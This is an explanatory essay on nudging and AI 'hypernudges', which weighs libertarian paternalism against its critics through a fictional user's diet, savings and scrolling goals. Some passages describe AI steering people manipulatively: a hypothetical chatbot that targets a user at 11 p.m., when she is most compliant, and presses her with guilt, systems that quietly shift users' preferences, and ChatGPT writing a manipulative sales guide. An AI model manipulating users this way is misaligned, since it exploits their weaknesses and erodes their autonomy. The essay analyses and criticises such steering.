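# Nudging and manipulation when AI steers people toward their own stated goals

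## What nudging is and what AI adds to it

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without banning any option or materially changing the incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in a 2008 book. Employers have since used nudges to raise retirement saving, and airlines have used them to sell travel insurance. AI systems can now do some of this nudging, and they can direct it toward goals a person has stated. People disagree about when that is help and when it is manipulation.

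Take Ruth, a payroll clerk with an AI assistant on her phone. In January she tells it that she wants to eat less meat, mostly for the climate's sake, to put more into her retirement account, and to spend less time on her social media feed. By April she is buying as much ground beef as before, her contribution has not moved, and she still scrolls until midnight. What she told the assistant are her stated goals. The distance between them and what she does is the say–do gap. (Eating less meat for the climate is also a professed moral ideal, meaning a stated goal whose main beneficiaries are others.)

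Ruth is fictional, but economists have measured gaps like hers. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2001 survey at a large US employer in which 68 percent of employees felt they were saving too little, 24 percent planned to save more soon, and 3 percent followed through. The paper also reports that when a large employer required new staff to decide by a deadline whether to join its plan, participation in the third month was 28 percentage points higher than when staff could sign up whenever they liked. Voluntary sign-up took two and a half years to catch up. This suggests that many people who say they save too little do want to save more and keep putting it off, rather than just giving the respectable answer.

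### Three biases behind the gap

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which can lead people to abandon plans they made in advance. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, looked for it among 389 grocery customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers ordered food a week ahead, and at delivery they got a surprise offer to swap up to four items. They could have chosen any of the resulting baskets a week earlier, yet 46 percent swapped something, and the baskets had less fruit and vegetables and more calories after the swaps. In later weeks, customers could lock in their orders beforehand. Of those who had swapped, 44 percent did so, compared with 60 percent of those who had not. This is a problem for any scheme that helps only people who ask for it.

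The evidence on present bias in food choices is mixed. *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Zeidler, 2024) analysed 3,666 choices at a college canteen and found no inconsistency over time at the level of the whole meal, although diners who declined the chance to commit themselves were present-biased. *Time Preferences and Food Choice* (Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, 2023) found that a short test of how strongly people favor the present predicts their grocery choices well. The bias seems to be real but to vary between people, so an assistant that assumed every user had it would misjudge many of them.

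Inertia is the tendency to stay with whatever is already in place, because changing it takes effort and attention. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A higher contribution would shrink Ruth's paycheck now, and she would feel that as a loss.

### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person: their order, wording and timing, and what happens if she does nothing. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) explains it with a hypothetical director of school cafeterias who discovers that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. The director could arrange the food for the children's good, for profit, for bribes from suppliers or at random. She could also try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", but what they pick depends on the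 arrangement. The food has to go somewhere, just as some product has to come first in Ruth's grocery app.

Putting the lentils first is a nudge, provided that Ruth can easily scroll past them, but taxing or banning beef is not. Wording can have a similar effect. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites the finding that patients are far more likely to accept a treatment when doctors describe it by its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, though the two figures carry the same information.

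A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. It can change what people do at once and still leave much of their long-run goal unmet. Beshears and colleagues report that when one large US company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, participation rose from 37 to 86 percent, and nearly two-thirds of those enrolled had changed nothing when the researchers looked. The effect on wealth was much smaller. A later analysis of four employers used first-year figures to estimate a gain equal to 2.2 percentage points on the contribution rate. The estimate fell to 0.6 points once the researchers allowed for employees who would have joined later anyway, employer contributions forfeited by employees who left, and money that people withdrew when they changed jobs.

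Defaults can also serve whoever sets them. Thaler and colleagues contrast a software installer that preselects the standard installation, which saves most users trouble, with one that preselects promotional email.

The best-known attempt to keep all three biases from reducing saving is Save More Tomorrow, a plan Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi. Employees agree now to save more after their next pay raise, so present bias has little effect. The increase comes out of the raise, so no paycheck shrinks. Further increases follow automatically until the employee opts out, which few people get around to doing. In Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler says, "Let's build inertia into the plan and make it work for us."

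At the first company to try the plan, a consultant met 286 employees, and 79 of them accepted his advice to save more immediately. Of the other 207, 162 joined the plan, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent over 40 months, according to Thaler and Benartzi's paper, *Save more tomorrow* (2004). These were volunteers at one firm, so the figures don't measure what the plan would do for people who never agreed to it. But they show that the habits behind a say–do gap can also help to close it.

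Bias-aware persuasion applies the same idea to arguments instead of arrangements. It uses knowledge of a person's predictable errors, either to exploit them or to offset them. Suppose Ruth's employer would add $40 a month if she saved more. "You could gain $40 a month" and "you are losing $40 a month" describe the same offer, but the second uses loss aversion. A reminder of her own plan just before she shops works against present bias instead. Whether either message is manipulation depends on one's theory of manipulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion by honest argument, and that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

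### What an AI system changes

An AI system can arrange options for Ruth alone and revise the arrangement by the evening, whereas the cafeteria director arranges one counter for everybody and perhaps revises it next term.

AI nudging starts with inference. Ruth has stated her goals, but her phone also holds evidence about when she fails at them. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024) lists the kinds of data software could use, such as how often a person checks social media, how quickly she answers messages, which sites she visits, and the mood of the text she types. The paper argues that software could work out from these data which biases she is prone to and which nudge would probably work on her. It is a position paper, so it predicts high accuracy but does not measure it.

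*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a system that chooses nudges to suit each user, with a prototype that encourages energy saving at home. The design collects clicks, hesitation times, time of day and even facial expressions. A language model then infers whether the user is thinking quickly or analytically, how much attention they can spare, and how far along they are in changing the habit. One component picks a suitable strategy, another writes the message, and a third checks the result against legal and ethical rules before the user sees it. Fifteen people tried the prototype and rated its interventions highly, which shows that it runs but not that it lowers energy use over time. One software architect who reviewed the design worried that an update to the language model could change how it classifies users,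 and so change how the whole system behaves.

A nudge can also work without a message. *Self++* (2026) describes augmented-reality displays that gently highlight the foods in a supermarket aisle that match the shopper's stated dietary goal.

The system then observes how the person responds and adjusts. Nallur and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many actions and keeps those that bring the desired response. Suppose Ruth ignores a lentil recipe at eight in the morning but orders the ingredients when it arrives at 5:40, on the bus home. The system sends the next recipe at 5:40. It can do this without a theory of why the timing works, and it could just as easily learn that she gives in most readily at eleven at night, when she is too tired to resist.

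Unlike a cafeteria counter, a chatbot can respond to objections. If Ruth says that lentils take too long, it can offer a fifteen-minute recipe or quote what she said in January about the climate. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. They report mixed evidence on tailoring the message to the individual, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or none. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the danger that a system that knows a person's values and weak spots could gradually shift that person's preferences while appearing to serve them. If Ruth states a different goal in June, it may be hard to tell whether the assistant caused the change.

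Ruth might also let an AI agent do the shopping, but the store's layout could still influence what she buys. Recent experiments cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* suggest that such agents are more susceptible than humans to choice architecture designed for humans.

### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of steering "hypernudging" before chatbots became common. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the map recalculates for each driver from live data. Yeung describes three feedback loops. The system adjusts the choices it offers a person based on her behavior and surroundings. It also sends data about her to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else. Finally, it revises her choices based on trends across the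 whole population. Scale also matters to Yeung, because a hump slows a car or two at a time, while a single change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people at once.

Stuart Mills, a behavioral economist, thought this left the relation between a nudge and a hypernudge unclear. Personalization cannot be the difference, Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues, because a simple script can personalize. One study sent high school students text messages about their college aid forms, with the wording depending on how far each student had got. Those texts changed only at set intervals and in response to one fact. Google Maps responds at once, and to many. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On this view a hypernudge is an arrangement of nudges, not an especially strong one, and Mills writes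 its task as a formula:

p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N)

The inputs a to N are whatever data the system can get. The system looks for the arrangement of choices that makes a chosen outcome most likely. The formula doesn't specify the outcome, which could equally be "Ruth buys less meat" or "Ruth stays on the feed for another ten minutes".

Mills identifies three burdens on users. The first is avoidance. A driver who takes a speed hump at full speed is done with it, but one who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions until she complies or switches it off. "Hypernudges follow," as Mills puts it. A social network that one's friends use is harder to switch off than a map. The second burden is understanding, since few users can work out how their clicks shape what they see next. The third is experimentation, because the system learns what works by trying things on people, including things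 they would not have wanted.

Google Maps is a more benign example of a hypernudge than it first appears, because the driver types in the destination and the app steers her toward that stated goal. Cases are harder when someone else sets the destination, or when the driver doesn't know she is being steered.

### Four versions of Ruth's case

Each version concerns Ruth's meat buying, and in each she remains free to buy meat.

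- Version A: Ruth opens her grocery app and sets meat-free products as her own default. This is a self-nudge, a nudge that a person sets up for herself. She can undo it with one tap.
- Version B: The app sets the same default, having learned of her goal from what she told the assistant in January. One tap still undoes it, but nothing tells her that the setting has changed.
- Version C: A chatbot has learned that Ruth is most compliant late in the evening. At eleven at night, after a long shift, it brings up what she said about the climate and asks how she can square that with the beef in her basket.
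- Version D: Ruth's employer pays for the chatbot and has picked less meat as its goal, hoping for lower health costs. The chatbot is polite and writes only in the daytime. The goal happens to match one of Ruth's, though the employer never asked her.

People who think carefully about such cases disagree about whose judgment defines the goal. It could be Ruth's in January, Ruth's on a Friday evening at the meat counter, or that of someone who claims to know her interests better than she does. They also disagree about whether a system may use her inertia or guilt to get the result she said she wanted, or may only give her reasons. Some would accept version B if the app announced the default. Others doubt that disclosure, meaning telling people that a nudge is present and what it is for, could be enough, especially for the chatbot in version C. If Ruth has not set up the steering herself, there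 is also disagreement about whether a majority of the public, the employer who pays, or only the law may authorize it.

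## The case for steering people toward their own goals

Thaler and Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, the view that nudging people toward better choices is legitimate if they can easily refuse. On this view, Ruth's grocery app does nothing wrong in principle by making meat-free products her default. In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein (2026) goes further and argues that anyone who cares about people's welfare should regard much nudging as ethically required.

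### Why somebody has to set the starting point

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, made the case to economists, many of whom used "paternalistic" as an insult. They mainly argued that an employer can't avoid choosing a default. If a new employee never returns the pension form, either some of her pay goes into the plan or none does, and the employer has to decide which. Contributing nothing seems neutral because people are used to it, but it isn't inherently the right default.

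An employer could try to avoid steering employees by making everyone tick yes or no to enrollment. Thaler and Sunstein reply that requiring a choice is also a way of designing the decision. Some employees would rather not have to choose, and the requirement isn't neutral, since it raises enrollment, though less than automatic enrollment does.

This argument defeats only the objection to influence as such, because some arrangement will influence Ruth whatever the app does. People can still reasonably object to particular nudges, as Sunstein (2015) accepts in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. The app has to list some product first, but nobody has to message Ruth at eleven at night, so the chatbot in version C needs a different defense. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a similar case, a cafeteria that moves its desserts to a separate counter. The director doesn't have to do this, and it makes dessert-eaters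 walk farther. Thaler and Sunstein defend the move on the grounds that some diners would welcome the help, because they give in to a dessert in front of them but can resist one across the room.

That defense needs evidence that people make mistakes by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein describe an experiment in which employees brought in their retirement statements and looked at the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their co-workers. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This result is more persuasive than an expert's opinion that the employees had invested badly, because the employees judged the portfolios themselves. But it doesn't show that an employer would know which portfolio suits each employee.

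The libertarian part of the view is that refusing should take almost no effort. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, add that an easy way out protects people from planners who are confused or have bad motives. That protection is limited, because opting out with one tap is easy only for users who notice there is something to undo, and the inertia that makes defaults work will also keep some people in a default that is bad for them.

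Thaler and Sunstein say a planner should ideally choose the default by comparing costs and benefits. Where that is impractical, they suggest three substitutes: choose what most people would pick if asked directly, make people choose, or take the option that the fewest people later leave. They admit that what most people would pick may itself depend on the default. Their pension example partly answers the worry that counting departures seems just as vulnerable to inertia. Few employees leave a plan after automatic enrollment, while many of those outside a plan take the trouble to join. Inertia discourages both moves, so the difference is some evidence of what employees want.

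### Better off, as judged by themselves

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible, but they left open who would do the measuring. They settled this in their 2008 book, writing that a nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, explains that this criterion limits what a paternalist may do. It doesn't answer the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept. His favorite comparison is a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the choice of destination to her. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends. Still, his final aim is people's welfare, and he treats their own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it.

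The test is easiest to apply when someone has a clear preference before the nudge. Sunstein's examples include Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, and who is glad to get his doctor's text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it. She is glad when the university enrolls her automatically. Ruth's retirement contribution seems to be such a case.

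Self-control problems are a little different, because part of the person resists. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packs. Joan drinks more than she would like, and cuts back when she learns that four out of five students at her university drink twice a month or less. Sunstein describes such people as both planners and doers, and says the nudge strengthens the planner. They welcome the help beforehand as well as afterward, so these nudges meet the criterion. Ruth's midnight scrolling is probably a self-control problem too.

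The economist Robert Sugden doubts that many people would admit to a self-control problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 70 percent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. He calls this a preliminary test, and the wording somewhat encouraged agreement, since it began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue. People who admit to the problem also may not want an app to manage it.

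The criterion is hard to apply when the nudge itself shapes the preference. Mary's employer enrolls her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would have liked that too. Either default leaves her better off by her own judgment, so the criterion doesn't determine which one the employer should choose. Sunstein advises investigating directly which plan would be better for her, or looking at what people pick when they are well informed and actively choosing. The criterion would still rule out a plan that Mary disliked.

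It also matters when people are asked whether they approve of a nudge. Sunstein gives the example of Jonathan, who enjoyed phoning friends from the car until vivid warnings put him off. Jonathan now can't imagine why anyone would do it, and he approves of the warnings, but only in retrospect. Sunstein sees a danger in relying on approval that comes only afterwards, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

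A dated record of what Ruth wanted in January, before any steering began, would help show whether her assistant had changed her preferences, but it wouldn't settle everything. Her wish to eat less meat for the climate's sake may be like the attitude of George, another of Sunstein's characters. George cares about both the environment and money. He is content with cheap coal power, and just as content after a new default switches him to slightly more expensive wind power. If Ruth would be equally happy with either dinner, the criterion gives the app little guidance.

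### Choice engines

Sunstein would like people to have something like a GPS device for choosing cars, pensions and refrigerators, and he calls it a choice engine. It asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. It doesn't have to use AI, but AI can help it cover more products and take more facts about the person into account. Sunstein introduced the idea briefly in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World?* (2024).

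The engine is supposed to correct two kinds of failure: missing information and what economists call internalities, the harms people do to their future selves. A car buyer may not know what a model will cost to run, and the engine can work it out from her mileage. For an internality, suppose a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more today and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer with strong present bias may know both figures and still choose the car with the lower price. The engine would count the later savings at a reasonable discount rate and rank the cars Good, Better and Best for her. She could still see the rest of the list and buy any car she liked.

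Studies cited by Sunstein disagree about how common this mistake is. In one, which looked at car buyers after misstated mileage figures were corrected, buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Others found that buyers do respond to gasoline prices, and that giving them thorough information about fuel economy did not change which cars they bought. Sunstein therefore says that regulators must demonstrate present bias before relying on it. He also assumes, without trying to prove it, that harm to Ruth at seventy can count as her own mistake. This requires that Ruth at seventy be the same person, whose interests she ought to weigh now.

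A choice engine can be more or less paternalistic. It might only list suitable pension plans, or it might enroll an employee in one and let her opt out. A more paternalistic version would require her to confirm her choice and make extra clicks before buying a plan with high fees. Sunstein calls such devices "light patterns", in contrast to the dark patterns that websites use to trap customers. At the extreme, an engine could forbid every plan but one, but it would no longer be libertarian because the employee would have no choice.

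Choice engines could also count harm to other people. Sunstein imagines one that adds the damage from carbon emissions to the price of each car, either by default or only when the buyer requests it. Ruth has told her assistant that she cares about the climate, so for her the engine would be acting on a request. For a user who has expressed no such concern, the default would promote somebody else's goal.

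### Why personalization matters

Critics of defaults complain that a default is the same for everyone even though people differ. Sunstein agrees, and opens *Brave New World?* with supporting evidence. Calorie labels seem to affect people with self-control problems less than people without them, so they may help least the people they are meant for. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them.

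Economists have begun to include such drawbacks when they evaluate nudges. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbors. The reports raised welfare overall, but by less than the usual methods suggest, because those methods leave out the drawbacks for recipients. Some households would even have paid to stop receiving the reports. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. Both reduced purchases of the products they warned about, yet a working-paper version concludes that they may have lowered welfare. This can happen when a nudge mainly changes the choices of people who had no need to change.

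Sunstein's answer to the complaint that one message can't suit everyone is a choice engine that knows its users and could send the message only to those who would benefit. It could propose one pension plan to a thirty-year-old and another to a sixty-year-old, and leave alone anyone who is already choosing well. This is a good answer in principle, but his evidence is about the failings of untargeted nudges, and he reports no trial in which a choice engine did better. When he tried ChatGPT himself, it gave him a list of large dogs for a suburban house, which he thought excellent, and a list of economical cars, which he thought pretty good. Those answers supplied information but didn't test whether AI can tell a bias from a preference.

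### Illustration: when a default pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A grocery app with 100 users is considering a meat-free default. For a user who really holds the goal of eating less meat, the default brings a gain of b = 10 points of welfare. For a user who doesn't hold it, the default costs c = 30 points, because she gets dinners she didn't want or has to keep changing the order. If q is the share of users who hold the goal, the average result per user is

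q × b − (1 − q) × c

and this is above zero when

q > c / (b + c)

With b = 10 and c = 30, q must exceed 30/40, or 0.75. If 60 of the 100 users hold the goal, they gain 600 points in total, but the other 40 lose 1,200. So a default can cause net harm even when it matches what most people want.

Making a default easier to refuse lowers the threshold. If a clear notice and a one-tap undo cut c to 5, the threshold drops to one third, and the same default yields a net gain of 400 points. *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to argue for policies that help people who make mistakes and do very little harm to people who don't. The silent default in version B loses much of this advantage, because a user who hasn't noticed the change won't undo it.

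Better inference leaves the threshold at 0.75 but lets the app apply the default to a selected group in which a higher share of people hold the goal. The table keeps the original costs and the same 100 users. With the rough guess, the app selects 70 percent of the users who hold the goal and 30 percent of those who don't. With the good guess, it selects 80 and 10 percent, respectively.

| Who gets the default | Hold the goal | Don't hold it | Share who hold it | Net result |
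| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% | −600 |
| Users picked by a rough guess | 42 | 12 | 78% | +60 |
| Users picked by a good guess | 48 | 4 | 92% | +360 |
| Only those who hold the goal | 60 | 0 | 100% | +600 |

With these numbers, even a targeted default does good only if the app is more than twice as likely to pick a user who holds the goal as one who doesn't. The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to go along with the default, which the research on labels gives reason to doubt. If users without the goal were twice as likely to go along, the threshold would rise to about 0.86.

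The sum assumes that the app could discover whether someone really holds the goal, but Ruth said one thing in January and does another on Friday evenings. An app could also raise q by changing its users. After six months of eating lentils, more of them might say they want to eat less meat, and the default would then pass a test it had failed at the start. The sum also allows small gains for four other people to offset one person's loss of 30, though they never asked her. And it counts only effects on the shoppers, though Ruth wanted to eat less meat for its effect on everyone else.

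Adding up the gains and losses from steering also gives no value to choosing itself. *Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute's reply to Sunstein, is mainly concerned with a choice engine that works well. It argues that people who accepted good recommendations for ten years would get out of practice at judging for themselves, while the engine decided which of their habits counted as biases. The essay cites a study in which high school students using ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. That study is about learning a school subject, which may not be much like buying groceries. But if steering did weaken people's judgment, measuring one purchase at a time would miss the loss.

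### The dangers Sunstein concedes

Sunstein expects some choice engines to be bad. A crude one might know only a customer's age and income, and would then have the same faults as a single default for everybody. The AI might also have biases of its own. He cites a 2023 paper about ChatGPT, which is old for this field, but the more recent finding that AI shopping agents can be more susceptible than humans to choice architecture also supports this concern. An engine with present bias would be poorly suited to helping Ruth overcome hers.

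Sunstein worries most about the people who build the engines. An employer's pension engine could enroll staff in plans with high fees. A system that has learned someone's tastes and weaknesses could frame her options so that she loses money. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it produced one. It advised showing customers much more expensive cars first, claiming that stock was limited, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price. It also added remarks about ethics, but Sunstein notes that a seller could easily ignore them.

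Personalization makes this problem worse, because the same data can be used to identify people who would welcome a nudge and people who are easy to exploit. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms largely to personalization, and think unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. The illustration assumed an app designed to have a positive net effect on its users. A seller would put its own profit into the formula, and better inference would then help the seller.

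Sunstein would update consumer protection law for AI, and suggests restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on the same menu. He thinks choice engines could bring very large benefits if the law prevents them from deceiving people, but doubts that they would reliably do so without regulation.

### Between coercion and leaving people alone

Libertarian paternalism has opponents on two sides. Coercive paternalists, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, think the state should sometimes stop people from making serious mistakes. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, they consider nudgers timid for recognizing human error but refusing to conclude that it can justify coercion. Antipaternalists think nudgers are arrogant. They suspect that many supposed errors are just preferences an outsider doesn't share, and they would at most offer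 boosts, which build a person's own skill at deciding.

*Coercive Paternalism vs. Libertarian Paternalism vs. Antipaternalism* (2025) places Sunstein's libertarian paternalism between coercive paternalism and antipaternalism. He grants that each rival is right in some areas, but argues that nudging often has significant advantages for both welfare and autonomy. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) describes when each approach makes sense. Nudges tend to work better than mandates when people differ, because those whom the nudge doesn't suit can refuse it. The case for a mandate gets stronger when all or most people make the same error. When people differ but are well informed and free of bias, leaving them alone makes sense because there is little to correct.

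Sunstein accepts some limits on free choice. He supports seat-belt laws, and thinks present bias might justify fuel-economy standards if the numbers are right. Under President Obama, the US Department of Transportation projected $633 billion in benefits from such standards. Drivers' savings on fuel made up 84 percent of that, so the government was mostly protecting drivers from their own choices. But a standard applies to people with very different needs, and Sunstein suggests that choice engines could supplement or perhaps replace it.

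Sunstein (2026) claims in *Liberal AI* that an engine that fits its advice to the person and leaves her free to refuse can respect her autonomy and dignity. His best argument for this may be the one in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people also choose whether to make a decision themselves. If Ruth finds grocery shopping tedious and wants the assistant to handle it, then making her decide between lentils and beef every week overrides her choice. This argument supports delegation when she has asked for it. Version B is harder to defend this way, because Ruth told the app what she wanted to eat but never said that it could decide for her.

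## The case for leaving people's choices alone

Someone can believe that Ruth eats badly and saves too little and still think her app should leave her alone. The most careful argument for this view comes from Sugden, the economist who doubts that many people would admit to a self-control problem. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he examines nudgers' defense that people want to make the choices a nudge leads them to, and leaves aside whether paternalism is wrong. He thinks Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses, and that switching between them makes their case look stronger than it is.

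### Is there a true preference to serve?

Sometimes the phrase refers to what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Nobody is in that condition, so the nudger has to work out what the person would choose if she were. Sugden calls this her latent preference. He says the idea treats her as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's errors would reveal her real wishes.

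To do that, the nudger needs a way of recognizing mistakes that doesn't already assume what the person wants, and Sugden finds none in the economists' work. Even with the mistakes removed, a person's preferences may depend on context, such as which dish is at the front of the counter. Suppose a diner with no bias takes salad when salad comes first and cake when cake comes first, because she likes both and would rather think about other things. The cafeteria director couldn't learn which dish she truly prefers by studying her, because she has no underlying preference between them.

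Sugden suspects that nudgers then rely on their own opinion. He quotes a passage in which Thaler and Sunstein list the health risks of obesity and conclude that many Americans can't be choosing the best diet for themselves. They infer the mistake from people's weight and, apart from remarking that some overeaters pay for help, don't identify an error in anyone's reasoning.

At other times the phrase refers to a judgment the person really makes and still acknowledges while failing to act on it. Sugden doesn't object to this sense. When Thaler removed a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were eating too fast, they thanked him immediately. But many of the cases in Thaler and Sunstein's book describe someone who eats a high-fat diet for years, with no warning until the heart attack. Sugden calls him Bill and points out that Bill thought all along that he was eating sensibly, so the diet wasn't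 an error as judged by Bill, though a doctor may know better.

Sugden imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who is overweight, knows what dieticians advise, and usually picks the cream cake, to show how few cases might involve self-control. She could answer that she always resolves to resist the cake and then can't. But she could also say that she loves rich food and has no wish to live to a great age, that she'll eat better in a few years, that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that the experts keep changing their minds. A psychologist might suspect a bias behind any of these other answers, but in each of them Jane endorses her choice. She might also say that she makes resolutions and breaks them when she's in the mood, because she doesn't believe in being obsessive. That could be an excuse for a weak will or a real liking for spontaneity. Either way, a nudger who corrects her can't claim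 to be acting on her judgment. Sugden guesses that few people would give the self-control answer, but he has no data.

### Sunstein's reply and Sugden's rejoinder

Sunstein answered that a nudger often needs no theory of an inner agent. Luke, who forgets to take his pills, and Edna, who keeps putting off joining the pension plan, have clear wishes before anyone nudges them. Sugden accepts these cases.

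Mary is a harder case for Sunstein. She would be content with whichever health plan her employer made the default, and he conceded that her own judgment can't decide between the plans. He told a similar story about Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. Thomas agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein assumed that Thomas would be happy with his decision either way.

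In his rejoinder, Sugden denied that Sunstein could assume this. Thomas approves of the operation while he thinks about it in his doctor's terms. If a medical website shows him the risks first shortly before surgery, he may wish he had refused. Likewise, Mary may be content with the cheap plan until she gets a hospital bill. A nudge changes the context in which someone judges, and the judgment may not last when the context changes again. Sunstein could say which of Thomas's judgments counts only by appealing to latent preferences, which Sugden thinks don't exist.

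Sugden and Sunstein also disagreed about how common self-control problems are. Sugden complained that Sunstein's online survey made it too easy to report one, because it asked about any issue, large or small, in any part of life. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if nobody did so twice, that is about 6 percent of users in a year. But many gamblers have no problem to solve, and some of those who do won't use the lock. Take-up was much higher in the grocery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues, where almost half of the customers who had swapped items later locked in their orders. So the answer probably depends a lot on the activity and on how easy the tool is to use.

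Sugden's point about Mary and Thomas still holds after the exchange. When a person's judgment changes with how the options are presented, a nudger who wants to help has to use some standard other than that judgment. Sunstein can accept this, since he accepts the label of paternalist. But Sugden thinks Sunstein and Thaler used the "as judged by themselves" criterion to deflect the charge of paternalism, and he wants nudgers to defend their paternalism openly.

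However, the argument from context also weakens the case for leaving people alone. If no presentation reveals what Thomas really wants, then the one he would have come across without the doctor doesn't reveal it either. The lack of interference from an app doesn't make Ruth's Friday beef her true preference, especially since the grocery store has arranged its shelves to sell things.

### Telling an error from a taste

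In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman are willing to assume that people have true preferences, and ask how an outsider could know them. The title refers to Friedrich Hayek's argument against socialist planning, which was that planners could never gather the scattered knowledge of local circumstances that people use to run their own affairs.

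One of their examples is about patience. A woman can have $85 in one year or $100 in two, and picks the $100. A year later, when the choice is $85 now or $100 in a year, she takes the $85. Suppose she discounts a one-year delay by 10 percent when both payments are in the future, but by 20 percent when she could have the money today. Then she compares:

Planning ahead: 0.90 × $100 = $90, which is more than $85, so she waits.

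On the day: 0.80 × $100 = $80, which is less than $85, so she takes the money.

A planner could make Ruth consistent by holding her to a discount factor of 0.90, and she would wait both times. Holding her to 0.80 would make her just as consistent, but she would take the $85 both times. Economists who want to tax unhealthy food have tended to assume that the patient figure is the true one. Rizzo and Whitman see no basis for this in the choices themselves. Ruth's app can't determine which of her choices are mistaken just from the fact that she is patient in January and impatient on Fridays.

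Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that many cases are easy. For example, his character Jones buys the more expensive of two identical radios. Jones also orders fish tacos out of habit, having forgotten that he no longer enjoys them. He thinks joining his employer's retirement plan is an excellent idea, but keeps putting it off until next month and takes five years to join. Sunstein grants that it isn't obvious whether people's calmer preferences should always take priority, but he thinks hard cases call for more careful thought rather than giving up.

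Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, answer that Sunstein's cases are easy because he has stipulated everything an outsider would have to find out. He stipulates that Jones sees no difference between the radios, whereas a real shopper might care about the styling. This criticism is fair for the radio case but less so for the retirement plan, since a real Jones could tell someone that he wanted to join.

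Sunstein develops his suggestion of looking at well-informed, active choosers in a paper on what he calls Hayekian behavioral economics. Sugden (2023), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, says this approach relies on a view of rationality that Hayek consistently criticized. Rizzo and Whitman make the more practical objection that people who understand finance tend to earn more, so they may save more because they can afford to. A low-paid worker who understood the savings plan equally well might still need the money now.

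An outsider may also mistake part of someone's plan for a lapse in self-control. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a dieter who allows herself dessert on weekends. Similarly, Ruth's beef on Fridays might make lentils bearable on the other days. Correcting a bias can even do harm if it was offsetting another. Someone with present bias may put too little effort into a distant goal, but if she also overestimates what her effort will achieve, she may end up trying about as hard as she should. An app that corrected her overestimate could lead her to quit.

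People also err in different directions. In a study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29 percent of people were present-biased about money, but 37 percent gave the future too much weight. A savings app that assumed everyone was present-biased would push more people in the wrong direction than in the right one.

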